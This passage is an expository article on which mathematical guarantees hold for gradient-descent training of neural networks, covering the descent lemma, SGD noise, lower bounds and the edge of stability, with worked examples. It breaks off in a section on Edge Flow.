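# Gradient-based training of neural networks as an optimisation process: what is guaranteed

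## Training a network, and five things a guarantee could mean

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means choosing those weights from data, and nearly all current networks are trained by some form of gradient descent. A computer works out which small change to the weights would reduce a measure of error fastest, changes them slightly in that direction, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. People usually say that this procedure minimises the error, but they use "minimises" to cover quite different results that mathematicians have proved, from the modest result that the error goes down to the ambitious one that the trained network will do well on new data.

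### Weights, loss and gradient

In the simplest kind of network, the input x is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function, often a curved one such as tanh, to every number in the result. All the weights together are written w, and the output is written f(x; w). Training also needs example inputs with their correct answers, and a rule that scores each output against its answer, such as the squared difference. The average score over the examples is the training loss, L(w), which depends only on the weights because the examples stay fixed.

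The goal of training is a low population loss, which is the expected loss on fresh data from the same source. Nobody can compute this exactly from a finite set of examples, so training uses the training loss instead. The generalisation gap is the population loss minus the training loss. The population loss is itself only a proxy for what matters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a network with a small loss may still be unfair, not robust, or badly calibrated, meaning that its degrees of confidence do not match how often it is right.

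A network with a single weight, f(x; w) = wx, shows the procedure. Suppose the two training examples are the input 1 with the answer 2, and the input 2 with the answer 3. The training loss is L(w) = ½[(w − 2)² + (2w − 3)²], and its slope at w is 5w − 8. Training starts at w = 0, where the loss is 6.5 and the slope is −8. At each step, gradient descent subtracts the slope times a small factor η, the learning rate, from the weight. With η = 0.1, the weight goes to 0.8, then 1.2, then 1.4, and the loss falls to 1.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The weight converges to 1.6, where the slope is zero and the loss is at its minimum of 0.1.

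With many weights, L has one slope for each weight, the partial derivative with respect to that weight, and the gradient ∇L(w) is the list of these slopes. The update becomes w → w − η∇L(w). A full-batch step computes the gradient on all the training data, which takes a lot of computation when there are millions of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates it on a small random batch, called a mini-batch. The estimate equals the full gradient on average, but almost every individual estimate is off. At w = 1.6 in the example above, the full gradient is zero, but the gradient is −0.8 on the first data point alone and +0.8 on the second. An SGD step on the first point moves the weight to 1.68 and raises the training loss from 0.1 to about 0.116. Theorems about SGD therefore concern averages or probabilities. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026), a set of lecture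 notes, covers both convergence in expectation (averaged over the random draws) and almost sure convergence (for all sequences of draws except a set of probability zero).

A point where the gradient is zero is called a stationary point, and full-batch gradient descent stays there if it reaches one. A stationary point may be a minimum, a maximum, or a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Curvature distinguishes these cases. In the one-weight example, the curvature is the second derivative (the rate at which the slope changes), which is 5. For many weights, the second derivatives form a square table called the Hessian matrix, whose eigenvalues are the curvatures along its principal directions. If all the eigenvalues are positive at a stationary point, the point is a local minimum; if some are positive and some negative, it is a saddle. The largest eigenvalue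 is called the sharpness, S. If there is an upper limit on how fast the gradient can change anywhere, that limit is called the smoothness constant, K.

### Five claims

Someone who asserts that training optimises could mean any of the following:

1. Some fixed function, the loss or another one, falls along the path of the weights.
2. The path ends at a stationary point, or closes in on one.
3. The path ends at a global minimum, a point with the lowest loss that any setting of the weights attains.
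4. It gets there in a number of steps that somebody could afford.
5. The result holds on unseen data, so that the population loss is low too.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails, and small examples are enough to show it.

Training can lower the loss at every step without converging to a stationary point. For example, the loss L(w) = ½w² has slope w. If gradient descent starts at w = 1 and uses learning rates of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, every step lowers the loss, but the steps shrink so quickly that w converges to ½, where the slope is also ½. Convergence theorems with shrinking learning rates commonly require the rates to add up to infinity, which excludes this case. A guarantee about where training "ends" must also allow for losses that have no minimum at any finite weight. One example is log(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows, and losses of this shape are common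 in classification.

A stationary point can also be a poor solution. Suppose a network has two weights in a row, f(x) = vux, and is trained on one example whose input and answer are both 1. The loss, (uv − 1)², is zero whenever uv = 1. If training starts at u = 1, v = −1, where the loss is 4, small gradient steps shrink both weights at the same rate, so v stays equal to −u and the weights approach u = v = 0. The gradient vanishes there, but the loss is 1. The Hessian at that point has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so it is a saddle. Only a carefully chosen start leads there, since the slightest push off the line v = −u sends the path on to a solution with zero loss. It is much harder to determine how far real networks also avoid bad stationary points, because their losses are non-convex, meaning that they lack the simple bowl shape on which every stationary point is a global minimum. *The Mathematics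 of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the theory for deep networks as "still largely unresolved".

Even a guaranteed arrival may take too long to be useful. A search that tried every combination of ten values for each of a thousand weights would certainly find the best point on its grid, but only after 10^1000 trials. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) proves a convergence rate for gradient descent on layered networks of any width and depth, provided the learning rate is small enough relative to the current weights and loss. After T steps on a network of d layers, the smallest squared gradient length so far is at most a constant times 1/T^(1/d). Making that bound ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many steps with two layers, and ten billion times as many with ten. The bound covers the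 worst case, and actual runs can be much faster, though Mu and Klabjan observed slower convergence with more layers when they trained networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. Their theorem bounds only the gradient, which can be small while the loss is high, as the saddle above shows.

Training can minimise the loss on its own data and still leave a network that does badly on new data. The one-weight network reached its global minimum at w = 1.6. Its two examples lie on the line y = x + 1. If that is the true rule, the right answer for a new input of 10 is 11, but the network outputs 16. The network is too rigid here. A network with enough weights can have the opposite problem and overfit, matching accidents of the training examples that new data do not share. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives overfitting as a case in which minimising the training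 loss deviates greatly from minimising the population loss.

### Two tests for having an objective

Claim 1 does not specify which function decreases. If an engineer takes small full-batch steps down the gradient of a loss, that loss decreases. But many training procedures alter the gradient before the step. Adam, the most widely used of them, rescales each component separately, and other methods drop a factor from the gradient or mix in past gradients. The altered steps may not decrease any function.

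A symmetry test can show whether a procedure's steps follow the gradient of any function. Suppose the procedure moves the weights against a direction field F, which assigns an arrow to every point w. If F is the gradient of some twice-differentiable function, then the derivative of its i-th component with respect to the j-th weight equals the derivative of its j-th component with respect to the i-th weight, because both are the same second derivative of that function, taken in different orders. The matrix of derivatives of F must therefore be symmetric. If even one pair of entries differs at one point, F is not the gradient of any such function around that point. Conversely, if the matrix is symmetric everywhere in a region without holes, F is the gradient of some function on that region.

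Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, applied this test to an update that is common in reinforcement learning (training by rewards) and proved that in general it is not the gradient of any function. They also note that failing the test does not by itself rule out convergence. An update can also pass the test but follow the gradient of the wrong function. *Backward-State Policy Is Part of the Learning Algorithm* (2026) describes an update that is on average exactly the gradient of the loss without rounding, but still differs from the update it should reproduce.

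The other, more lenient test is whether the process has a Lyapunov function, a notion from the study of stability. This is a fixed function whose value never increases as the process runs. The process need not follow the function's gradient.

The two tests can disagree, as a loss with two weights shows. Let L = ½(x² + y²) + ½xy. Its gradient is (x + y/2, y + x/2). Doubling the second component, as if the y weight had a learning rate twice as large, gives the field F = (x + y/2, x + 2y). The derivative of its first component with respect to y is ½, and that of its second component with respect to x is 1. These differ, so F is not the ordinary gradient of any function. A walk around a square also shows this. If F were the slope of some landscape, the climbs along any closed loop would add up to zero, since the walker returns to the starting height. From (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and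 back, the climbs are ½, 2, −1 and −1, which add up to ½.

Yet L goes down if the steps against F are small enough. For very small steps, its rate of change is minus the dot product of ∇L and F, or −[(x + y/2)² + 2(y + x/2)²], which is negative everywhere except at the origin, where L has its minimum. From (1, 1), where L = 1.5, a step with η = 0.1 leads to (0.85, 0.7), where L is about 0.90. A step with η = 1 from the same point leads to (−0.5, −2), where L is 2.625.

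### Measuring distance differently

The tests no longer conflict once the gradient is fully defined. The direction of steepest descent is the one that lowers the function most for a step of a given length, so it depends on how one measures length. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018), in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function*, illustrate this with a mountaineer who plans a route by drawing a line at right angles to the contours on a map. If the map is sheared, the same rule produces a different route that still leads uphill.

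A metric specifies how to measure the length of a step. It is a symmetric matrix G, which may vary from point to point, such that a small step d has squared length dᵀGd, and this is positive for every nonzero step. The gradient under G is G⁻¹ times the list of partial derivatives. For ordinary distance, G is the identity matrix, so the gradient is just that list. In the example, suppose the squared length of a step is (change in x)² + ½(change in y)². Then G⁻¹ doubles the second component, and the gradient of L under this metric is exactly F. Plain gradient descent also follows the same path if one replaces y with the coordinate y/√2. F failed the symmetry test only because the usual form of the test assumes ordinary distance, and GF passes it.

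Many training methods fit this pattern. Newton's method takes its metric from the Hessian. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) writes many update rules as a force times a metric, plus terms for bias and noise. These rules include Adam and the change of a population under natural selection.

The example is a case of a general theorem that Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) proved in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*. If a function strictly decreases along a continuous process wherever the process is moving (a strict Lyapunov function), then some metric makes the process gradient descent on that function at every point where it is not at rest. The rest points can be an exception. Surace and colleagues give the example of the motion dx/dt = −x and the function x⁴, where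 the metric would have to be 4x², which is zero at x = 0 and so is not a valid metric there. Bárta, in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, shows that where paths spiral into a rest point, as damped oscillations often do, no metric extends to that point for any twice continuously differentiable Lyapunov function.

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, extended the idea to learning rules that move in discrete steps, provided the steps are small enough. They also showed that if ψ is the angle between the update and the ordinary downhill direction, the least distorted metric available stretches its most stretched direction (1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|) times as much as its least stretched one. At the point (1, 1) in the example, the angle is about 18 degrees and the ratio is about 1.9. The ratio grows without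 limit as the angle approaches 90 degrees, where the update stops lowering the loss.

Shoji and colleagues take their result as support for the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. Surace and colleagues, writing about theories of the brain, had drawn a more sceptical lesson from the same freedom to choose a metric. A metric on n weights has n(n + 1)/2 entries to choose at every point, and unless something constrains the choice, knowing that a system does gradient descent helps little in predicting its path. For guarantees about training, the sceptical reading seems better. Once some function falls along the path, little more is needed for a suitable metric to exist, so the label of gradient descent adds little to claim 1 and implies nothing about where the path ends. The label also doesn't single out an objective. Small steps against F lower L, but they also lower x² + y²,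 which nobody used in building F, and away from the origin there is a metric under which F is the gradient of that function as well.

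## Why a small enough step lowers the loss

The gradient gives the slope of the loss only at the current weights. The slope changes as the weights move, so a long step can carry them past the bottom of a valley and up the other side. A step lowers the loss if the slope doesn't change too much along the way. Suppose there is a smoothness constant K such that the gradient changes by at most K times the distance between any two settings of the weights. Then every small enough step lowers the loss, a result known as the descent lemma. The lemma also gives an upper bound on the number of steps needed to make the gradient small.

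### The descent lemma

Suppose the weights move from w to w + s. If the slope stayed as it was at w, the loss would change by the dot product ∇L(w)·s. After a fraction t of the step, however, the gradient may differ from ∇L(w) by up to Kt‖s‖, where ‖s‖ is the length of the step, so the rate at which the loss changes along the step may be off by up to Kt‖s‖². Adding up these errors from t = 0 to t = 1 gives at most ½K‖s‖², and therefore

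L(w + s) ≤ L(w) + ∇L(w)·s + ½K‖s‖².

In gradient descent the step is s = −η∇L(w). Putting this into the inequality gives the lemma:

L(w − η∇L(w)) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − Kη/2)‖∇L(w)‖².

If the learning rate η is below 2/K, the factor in brackets is positive, so every step lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed drop is largest at η = 1/K, where it equals ‖∇L(w)‖²/(2K).

In the one-weight network above, the slope was 5w − 8, so K is 5 and the limit on η is 0.4. For the first step, from w = 0 with η = 0.1, the lemma guarantees a drop of at least 0.1 × 0.75 × 64 = 4.8, and the loss fell by 4.8, from 6.5 to 1.7. The bound is exact here because the curvature is the same everywhere. With η = 0.4, the first step would land on the other side of the minimum at w = 3.2, where the loss is 6.5 again. With η = 0.5, it would land at w = 4, where the loss is 14.5.

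This establishes claim 1, with the training loss itself as the function that falls. Claim 2 follows by adding up the drops. With η = 1/K, each step lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2K). The loss starts at L₀ and cannot go below its lower limit L*, so all the drops together come to at most L₀ − L*. Hence, over T steps,

smallest ‖∇L‖² ≤ 2K(L₀ − L*)/T.

For example, suppose K = 100, L₀ − L* = 2, and we want a gradient of length 0.01 or less, so that ‖∇L‖² ≤ 0.0001. The bound then guarantees that we reach one within 2 × 100 × 2/0.0001 = 4 million steps. For a gradient ten times shorter, the bound is a hundred times larger. The number of weights does not appear in the formula, so the guarantee is the same for two weights as for two billion if K and L₀ − L* are the same.

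### What noise costs

Ghadimi and Lan (2013), in *Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming*, carried this argument over to SGD. They assumed that the gradient estimate is right on average and that its mean squared error is at most some number σ². On average, the term ∇L(w)·s is then the same as with the exact gradient. The squared length of the step is not, because noise makes the estimate longer on average, and this adds a term to the lemma:

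average loss after the step ≤ L(w) − η(1 − Kη/2)‖∇L(w)‖² + ½Kη²σ².

The added term does not vanish as the weights approach a stationary point. At the minimum of the one-weight loss, the two examples gave gradients of −0.8 and +0.8, so the mean squared error of a one-example gradient is 0.64. With η = 0.1 the added term is ½ × 5 × 0.01 × 0.64 = 0.016, exactly the amount by which an SGD step from the minimum raised the loss. So under SGD the training loss is not a Lyapunov function, even on average. It tends to fall while the gradient is large compared with the noise, but it can rise near a minimum.

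A smaller learning rate reduces the noise term but also slows progress. If η is at most 1/K, summing over T steps shows that the squared gradient length, averaged over the run, is at most

2(L₀ − L*)/(ηT) + Kησ².

The best fixed η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and the bound then falls as 1/√T instead of 1/T. With the numbers used above and σ² = 1, the best η is 0.0000005, and the guarantee requires 160 billion steps, 40,000 times as many as with exact gradients. Each step takes much less computation, though, and on these bounds SGD needs less overall if a full-batch gradient takes more computation than 40,000 mini-batch gradients.

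A full-batch run can measure the gradient at every step and keep the best point. SGD has only noisy estimates of the gradient, so Ghadimi and Lan's method returns the weights from a randomly chosen step, and the guarantee holds on average over that choice. The assumption about σ² is also stronger than it looks. In the one-weight network, the mean squared error at w is (3w − 4)², which grows without limit as w moves away from 4/3.

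### Lower bounds

*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) proves that no method can beat these rates if it may assume only a smoothness constant K and a limit on L₀ − L*. For any method, there is a function of this kind on which it needs at least a constant times K(L₀ − L*)/ε² steps to reach a point where the gradient has length at most ε. Gradient descent matches this bound up to the constant. The bound holds even for methods that use random choices and receive the second and all higher derivatives at every point they try.

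The proof uses functions built like a chain. At each point the method tries, the derivatives reveal at most one more coordinate that matters, and the gradient is small only where a great many of these coordinates are nonzero. Such functions need many weights, about twice the number of steps in the bound for a deterministic method. With only a few weights, even a grid search can take fewer steps than gradient descent does in the worst case. Large networks have more than enough weights for the construction, but their losses may not resemble it.

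Extra assumptions about the function help, though not by much. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) shows that for methods that use only gradients and make no random choices, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 1/ε^(8/5), even on functions that are as smooth as one likes. For ε = 0.01 and ignoring constants, that is about 1,600 steps instead of 10,000.

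In *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved a lower bound of a constant times K(L₀ − L*)σ²/ε⁴ on the number of noisy gradient estimates needed, which SGD matches. They modified the chain so that each estimate reveals the next coordinate with a probability of only about ε²/σ². A method then needs about σ²/ε² estimates to find each coordinate, so the noise multiplies the number of estimates the search requires. On convex functions the noise only adds to that number, which makes the task far easier.

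A method can avoid this bound if the mini-batch gradients themselves change smoothly, on average, as the weights move. It computes the gradient of one mini-batch at two nearby points and uses the difference, in which much of the noise cancels. Such methods need on the order of 1/ε³ steps, and Arjevani and colleagues showed that this is also the best possible under these assumptions. For ε = 0.01, that is about a hundredth of the steps the earlier bound requires, again ignoring constants.

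### Why networks have no single K

All these results require a single K that holds for every setting of the weights, but ordinary networks have no such K. One example is the network f(x) = vux from the previous section, with its loss (uv − 1)². The loss is zero wherever uv = 1, and the sharpness at those points is 2(u² + v²). At u = v = 1, the sharpness is 4 and a learning rate of 0.1 is safe. At u = 100, v = 0.01, the network computes the same function, but the sharpness is about 20,000, so the learning rate must stay below about 0.0001.

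Even if the loss only falls, which keeps the weights out of any region where it is higher than at the start, there may be no single K that holds everywhere they could still go. The solutions uv = 1 extend to infinity with ever greater sharpness, and no limit on the loss excludes them. If the weights do stay within a bounded region, some K holds there, but choosing η to suit that K requires knowing the region in advance, and its extent depends on η.

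Several weaker conditions let the limit on curvature grow with the length of the gradient or with the value of the loss. Mu and Klabjan object that researchers have mostly checked these conditions by experiment, and that deep networks do not satisfy them. The two-weight example supports the second point, because the gradient and the loss are both zero along the solutions uv = 1 while the curvature grows without limit, so no function of the gradient's length or of the loss can bound it.

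### Steps that shrink as the weights grow

Mu and Klabjan instead derived a limit from the structure of the network. They assumed that the fixed function in each layer is smooth and grows no faster than a straight line. Tanh meets both conditions, but the popular ReLU function, max(0, x), is not smooth because it has a kink at zero. They also assumed that the score for each example is a smooth function of the network's output. Working layer by layer, they showed that in a network of d layers, the change in the gradient over a step is at most the product of the distance moved, a polynomial of degree 2d − 2 in the sizes of the weight vector at the start and end of the step, and a factor that depends on the loss. This is a generalised form of smoothness, with K replaced by a quantity that grows with the weights.

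A new descent lemma follows for full-batch gradient descent, provided the learning rate at each step is

η = 1/[ρ(1 + √L(w))(1 + ‖w‖ + ‖w‖² + … + ‖w‖^(2d−2))],

where ρ depends on the depth, the width, the data and the functions used. Each step then lowers the loss by at least η‖∇L‖²/(2d). The drops cannot add up to more than the initial loss, so the gradient must become small unless the learning rates shrink too fast. They shrink if the weights grow, but small steps also limit how fast the weights can grow. Mu and Klabjan proved that ‖w‖^(2d−2) grows at most like T^((d−1)/d). In that worst case the learning rates of T steps add up to about T^(1/d), and this is where the rate of 1/T^(1/d) comes from. If the weights stay within a known radius, a constant learning rate suffices and the familiar 1/T returns at any depth.

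The theorem is an advance because it holds for any data and any starting weights, but the learning rates it prescribes are too small for practical training. For a network with four layers, none wider than 512, ρ is about a billion even when every other constant in it takes its smallest allowed value. With a weight vector of length 10, the learning rate is then below 10⁻¹⁵. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Mu and Klabjan kept the dependence on the weights and the loss but replaced the constants with a tuned factor, and they used mini-batches. Training converged faster and more steadily than with constant learning rates. This supports the form of the rule, though the theorem does not cover those runs.

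Whether depth must slow training remains open, since an upper limit on the number of steps does not show that any network needs that many. Mu and Klabjan observed the slowdown in networks whose layers all reuse roughly the same weights, so extra layers add no new ones. The two-layer network was an exception, starting fast and then levelling off at a higher loss than all the others. When they trained it ten times longer, its loss hardly moved while its weights kept growing, which suggested to them a stationary point at infinity. The theorem allows for this because it concerns only the gradient, not whether the weights converge.

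### When the weights converge to one point

Bounded weights can fail to converge even when the gradient tends to zero. For example, a smooth loss can have a valley that spirals towards a circle of stationary points. Weights that follow this valley keep going round forever, although the loss keeps falling and the gradient tends to zero.

The Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality rules this out. It requires that around every point w* there are constants c > 0 and α between 0 and 1 such that, for all w near w*,

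|L(w) − L(w*)|^α ≤ c‖∇L(w)‖.

So if the loss at w differs from its value at w*, the gradient at w cannot be too small. For L(w) = w⁴ and w* = 0, the inequality holds with α = ¾ and c = ¼.

The inequality limits how far the weights can travel. Let h be the amount by which the loss exceeds its limiting value. When the steps are very small, moving the weights a short distance lowers h by that distance times ‖∇L‖, which is at least h^α/c. So h^(1−α) falls by at least (1 − α)/c per unit of distance. Since h^(1−α) cannot drop below zero, the rest of the path is at most c·h^(1−α)/(1 − α) long. Because this length is finite, the weights converge to a single point rather than circling forever. For w⁴ the formula gives a length of |w|, which is exactly the distance to the minimum.

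Łojasiewicz proved that every analytic function (one that equals its power series around each point) satisfies such an inequality. If a network's layers use analytic functions such as tanh, its squared-error training loss is analytic too. In *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods*, Ibragimov and Jentzen (2026) used this to prove that plain gradient descent and eleven of its variants each converge to a single stationary point. The variants include Adam and momentum, which steps along a running average of past gradients.

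They wrote all these methods as one update, in which a matrix rescales a mixture of the current gradient and the running average. The theorem has these conditions:

- The gradients are exact, apart from errors that fade away as training proceeds.
- The weights stay bounded.
- The learning rate at step n shrinks like 1/n^ν, with ν above ¾ and at most 1.
- The matrix neither grows without limit nor shrinks any direction towards zero, once the factor 1/n^ν is taken out.

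Shrinking steps matter for momentum because they keep recent weights close together, so the running average of gradients approaches the current gradient. The loss may still rise at some steps, but the total of these rises is finite. Ibragimov and Jentzen therefore add to the loss a term covering all the rises still to come, and this sum never increases. It serves as a Lyapunov function, but it depends on the step number as well as the weights, so it does not quite satisfy claim 1 as stated.

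Boundedness is the hardest of these conditions to check, and the theorem simply assumes it. The guaranteed rate of convergence is also slow. With ν = 1, the bound on the excess loss shrinks like 1/log n, so halving it means roughly squaring the number of steps. With ν just above ¾, halving it takes about 16 times as many steps. In both cases the bound contains a constant that exists for each run but whose value the theorem does not give, so the bound can't be used to decide when to stop. The fading errors also do not include ordinary mini-batch noise, which matters a great deal for Adam.

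### A result for SGD

*Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026) does prove that the weights stay bounded under mini-batch noise, but for deep linear networks, which are much simpler. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in a row, with no curved function in between. It can compute only what a single matrix could, yet its loss is non-convex and has no single K, as the example vux shows.

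Adding a penalty to the squared-error loss can stop the weights from growing without bound during SGD. The penalty is a constant times (½‖w‖²)^β, where β is at least the number of layers, so it grows at least as fast as the rest of the loss as the weights grow. If the constant is large enough, or β is above the number of layers, the penalty's gradient pulls large weights back towards zero, whichever mini-batch SGD draws. The learning rates must start small enough that this pull does not overshoot, then shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Under these conditions, the gradient of the penalised loss tends to zero with probability one, and the weights approach the set of its stationary points.

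Weight decay, the usual penalty in practice, corresponds to β = 1. The theorem excludes this case because it requires at least two layers. Nguegnang and colleagues also tried penalties with a smaller β than the theorem allows, together with learning rates that shrink more slowly, and the weights still stayed bounded. The theorem's conditions may therefore be stricter than necessary. They describe the case without a penalty as open.

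Claims 1 and 2 are thus theorems about training runs unlike ordinary ones. An engineer usually trains a nonlinear network on mini-batches, finds the learning rate by trial and error, and stops after a set number of steps. The noise in such a run does not fade, nobody has shown beforehand that the weights will stay bounded, and the learning rate is many orders of magnitude larger than Mu and Klabjan's rule permits. In full-batch training, the learning rate is often too large even for the sharpness at the current weights, so the descent lemma no longer guarantees that the next step lowers the loss.

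## Training with steps too large for that argument

When the curvature is the same everywhere, the descent lemma's limit on the learning rate is exact. The loss L(x) = ½Sx² has slope Sx, so each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηS, and descent diverges once S exceeds 2/η. Suppose S = 10. With η = 0.15, the factor is −0.5, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks towards the minimum at zero. With η = 0.2, the factor is −1, and x alternates between two points forever. With η = 0.21, the factor is −1.1, so each step multiplies the loss by 1.21, and after 50 steps the loss is about 14,000 times its initial value.

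With many weights, the same thing happens separately along each principal direction of the Hessian, and a single direction with curvature above 2/η is enough for divergence. The curvature of a network's loss varies, but a quadratic still approximates the loss well close to a stationary point. In *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent*, Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) used this to prove that, from almost all starting weights, gradient descent does not converge to any stationary point with sharpness above 2/η. The proof requires continuous second derivatives and some technical conditions on the update.

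### The edge of stability

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that in full-batch training of neural networks, the sharpness usually rises until it reaches 2/η, then hovers around that value. Meanwhile, the training loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run rather than diverging.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, tracked this in a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it on part of CIFAR-10 with a squared-error loss and η = 0.01, so that 2/η is 200. The sharpness reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, and the swings grew until the training loss was rising. The quadratic picture predicts all of this. The sharpness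 then fell rapidly to below 200 and the swings died down, whereas the quadratic picture predicts that they will keep growing. The sharpness began to rise again, and the cycle repeated. From about step 3,600 a second eigenvalue of the Hessian was also at 200, and the weights were swinging in two directions at once.

Why the sharpness rises in the first place is still unexplained. Why it stops rising is much better understood.

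### How swings reduce the sharpness

The two-weight network f(x) = vux shows the mechanism in exact form. Its loss is r², where r = uv − 1 is the error. Working out one step of gradient descent shows that it turns u² − v² into

(u² − v²)(1 − 4η²r²).

Infinitely small steps would leave u² − v² unchanged, because the correction at each step is proportional to η². Larger steps shrink the difference, especially when the error is large. At a solution, the sharpness is 2(u² + v²), which equals 2√((u² − v²)² + 4), so shrinking the difference leads to flatter solutions.

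Suppose η = 0.1, which puts the limit on sharpness at 20, and training starts at u = 3.3, v = 1/3. The loss there is only 0.01, but the nearby solutions have a sharpness of about 22. The error changes sign at every step and grows, and after 15 steps the loss has reached 0.57. By then the swings have reduced u² − v² enough that the error begins to shrink, and the weights settle at a solution with a sharpness of about 17.8. But if the error exceeds about 7.1, the factor 1 − 4η²r² drops below −1, so u² − v² grows in magnitude and the run may diverge.

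Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that the same effect occurs for a large class of losses. Their argument expands the loss one order further than the descent lemma does. Suppose the weights are displaced by a distance x from some centre w, along the sharpest direction, which has unit vector e. The gradient there is approximately

∇L(w + xe) ≈ ∇L(w) + xS(w)e + ½x²∇S(w).

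The first term is the gradient at the centre. The second produces the swings, as in the quadratic example. The third appears because the curvature varies from place to place, and ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest. Since the update subtracts η times the gradient, it includes a gradient descent step on the sharpness, with step size ½ηx². This step is negligible while x is small, but doubling the swing makes it four times as large. Large swings therefore reduce the sharpness quickly, which makes the swings shrink.

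The expansion is only local, so it can't guarantee that a run won't diverge before the sharpness comes down. Ahn and colleagues trained three versions of a small network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with step size η = 2/30. The versions with tanh and ReLU activations trained successfully, while the one with no nonlinear activation diverged. They suggest that functions such as tanh help by flattening the loss away from its minimum, which keeps the gradients there small and the weights within a bounded region.

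### The path of the averaged weights

The individual swings are hard to predict, and with several directions at the edge they are often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues instead asked where the weights go on average. Let w now stand for the weights averaged over many swings, and σ² for the average of x². Swings to opposite sides cancel, so the second term of the expansion averages to zero. The third does not, because x² is never negative. In continuous time, the averaged weights follow

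dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)].

To find σ², Cohen and colleagues relied on the observation that the sharpness stops rising at 2/η. Along this path it changes at the rate

dS/dt = −η∇L·∇S − ½ησ²‖∇S‖².

The first term is the change that ordinary descent would cause, and the second is the reduction due to the swings. If ordinary descent would raise the sharpness, the two cancel when

σ² = −2(∇L·∇S)/‖∇S‖².

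Putting this value back into the equation for w gives

dw/dt = −η[∇L − (∇L·∇S/‖∇S‖²)∇S].

The expression in brackets is the gradient without its component along ∇S, so the averaged weights go downhill as far as they can without raising the sharpness, moving along the boundary of the region where S is at most 2/η. If ordinary descent would lower the sharpness, σ² is zero and the path leaves the boundary. Cohen and colleagues call this path the central flow. Away from the boundary, it matches gradient flow, the path that gradient descent follows when its steps are infinitely small. They also extended the equation to any number of directions at the edge.

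Along the central flow, the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −η‖∇L‖² sin²θ,

where θ is the angle between ∇L and ∇S. This is never positive, so the training loss is a Lyapunov function again, though only for the averaged weights. The constraint does slow things down. If the downhill direction is at 60 degrees to ∇S, for example, the loss falls three quarters as fast as it would under gradient flow from the same point. The loss that an engineer sees during training is also higher than the loss on the central flow, by σ²/η on average, because the actual weights are up on the sides of the valley while their average lies near the floor. When the recorded loss rises, the swings may have grown even though the average is still going downhill.

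The central flow rescues claim 1 in this weaker form but not claim 2, because it can stop where the gradient isn't zero. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, studied a loss with this behaviour:

L(x, y) = ½(y + x)x² − 0.01(x + y).

The loss has a valley along x = 0, where the sharpness is about y and the loss falls slowly as y increases. Gradient flow would increase y forever. Under gradient descent with learning rate η = 0.3, y climbs to about 2/0.3 = 6.7 and, after some fluctuations, stays there, while x keeps jumping between roughly 0.14 and −0.14. The loss is lower further along the valley, but gradient descent with this learning rate cannot stay there.

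### How much of this is proved

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) describes a theorem that Damian and colleagues proved for full-batch descent. For on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, the actual weights stay close to a run of gradient descent confined to the region where S is at most 2/η, plus the predicted swings around that run. Here α = −∇L·∇S measures how strongly ordinary descent pushes the sharpness up. The theorem requires that no more than one eigenvalue is near 2/η during this time and that the higher derivatives of the loss satisfy several bounds.

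The central flow covers more cases, but its derivation is heuristic. Cohen and colleagues drop higher-order terms, assume that the swings are fast compared with everything else, and impose the cap on sharpness because experiments show one. Their evidence is numerical and comes only from full-batch training. In the vision transformer, the central flow stayed close to the actual weights while gradient flow drifted far away, and the formula for σ² matched the measured variance of the swings. Tests on several other kinds of network gave similar results. The predictions were less accurate at very large learning rates and after sudden spikes in the loss, which were more common with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, than with squared error.

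Berthier looked for a limit in which the central flow would be exact. He wrote the loss as g + εh, where g is a valley with steep sides, h is a gentle slope along its floor, and ε is small. Training then has three separate timescales. The weights swing from side to side at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over about 1/√ε steps, and the weights drift along the valley over about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε tends to zero, the drift becomes the central flow. Berthier describes the derivation as formal rather than rigorous. The derivation also assumes that the limiting path stays where the sharpness is at most 2/η, and he notes that this assumption fails for some artificial losses.

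Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, avoids imposing the cap. His model has one equation each for the centre of the swings, their direction and their size x. The size follows

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x,

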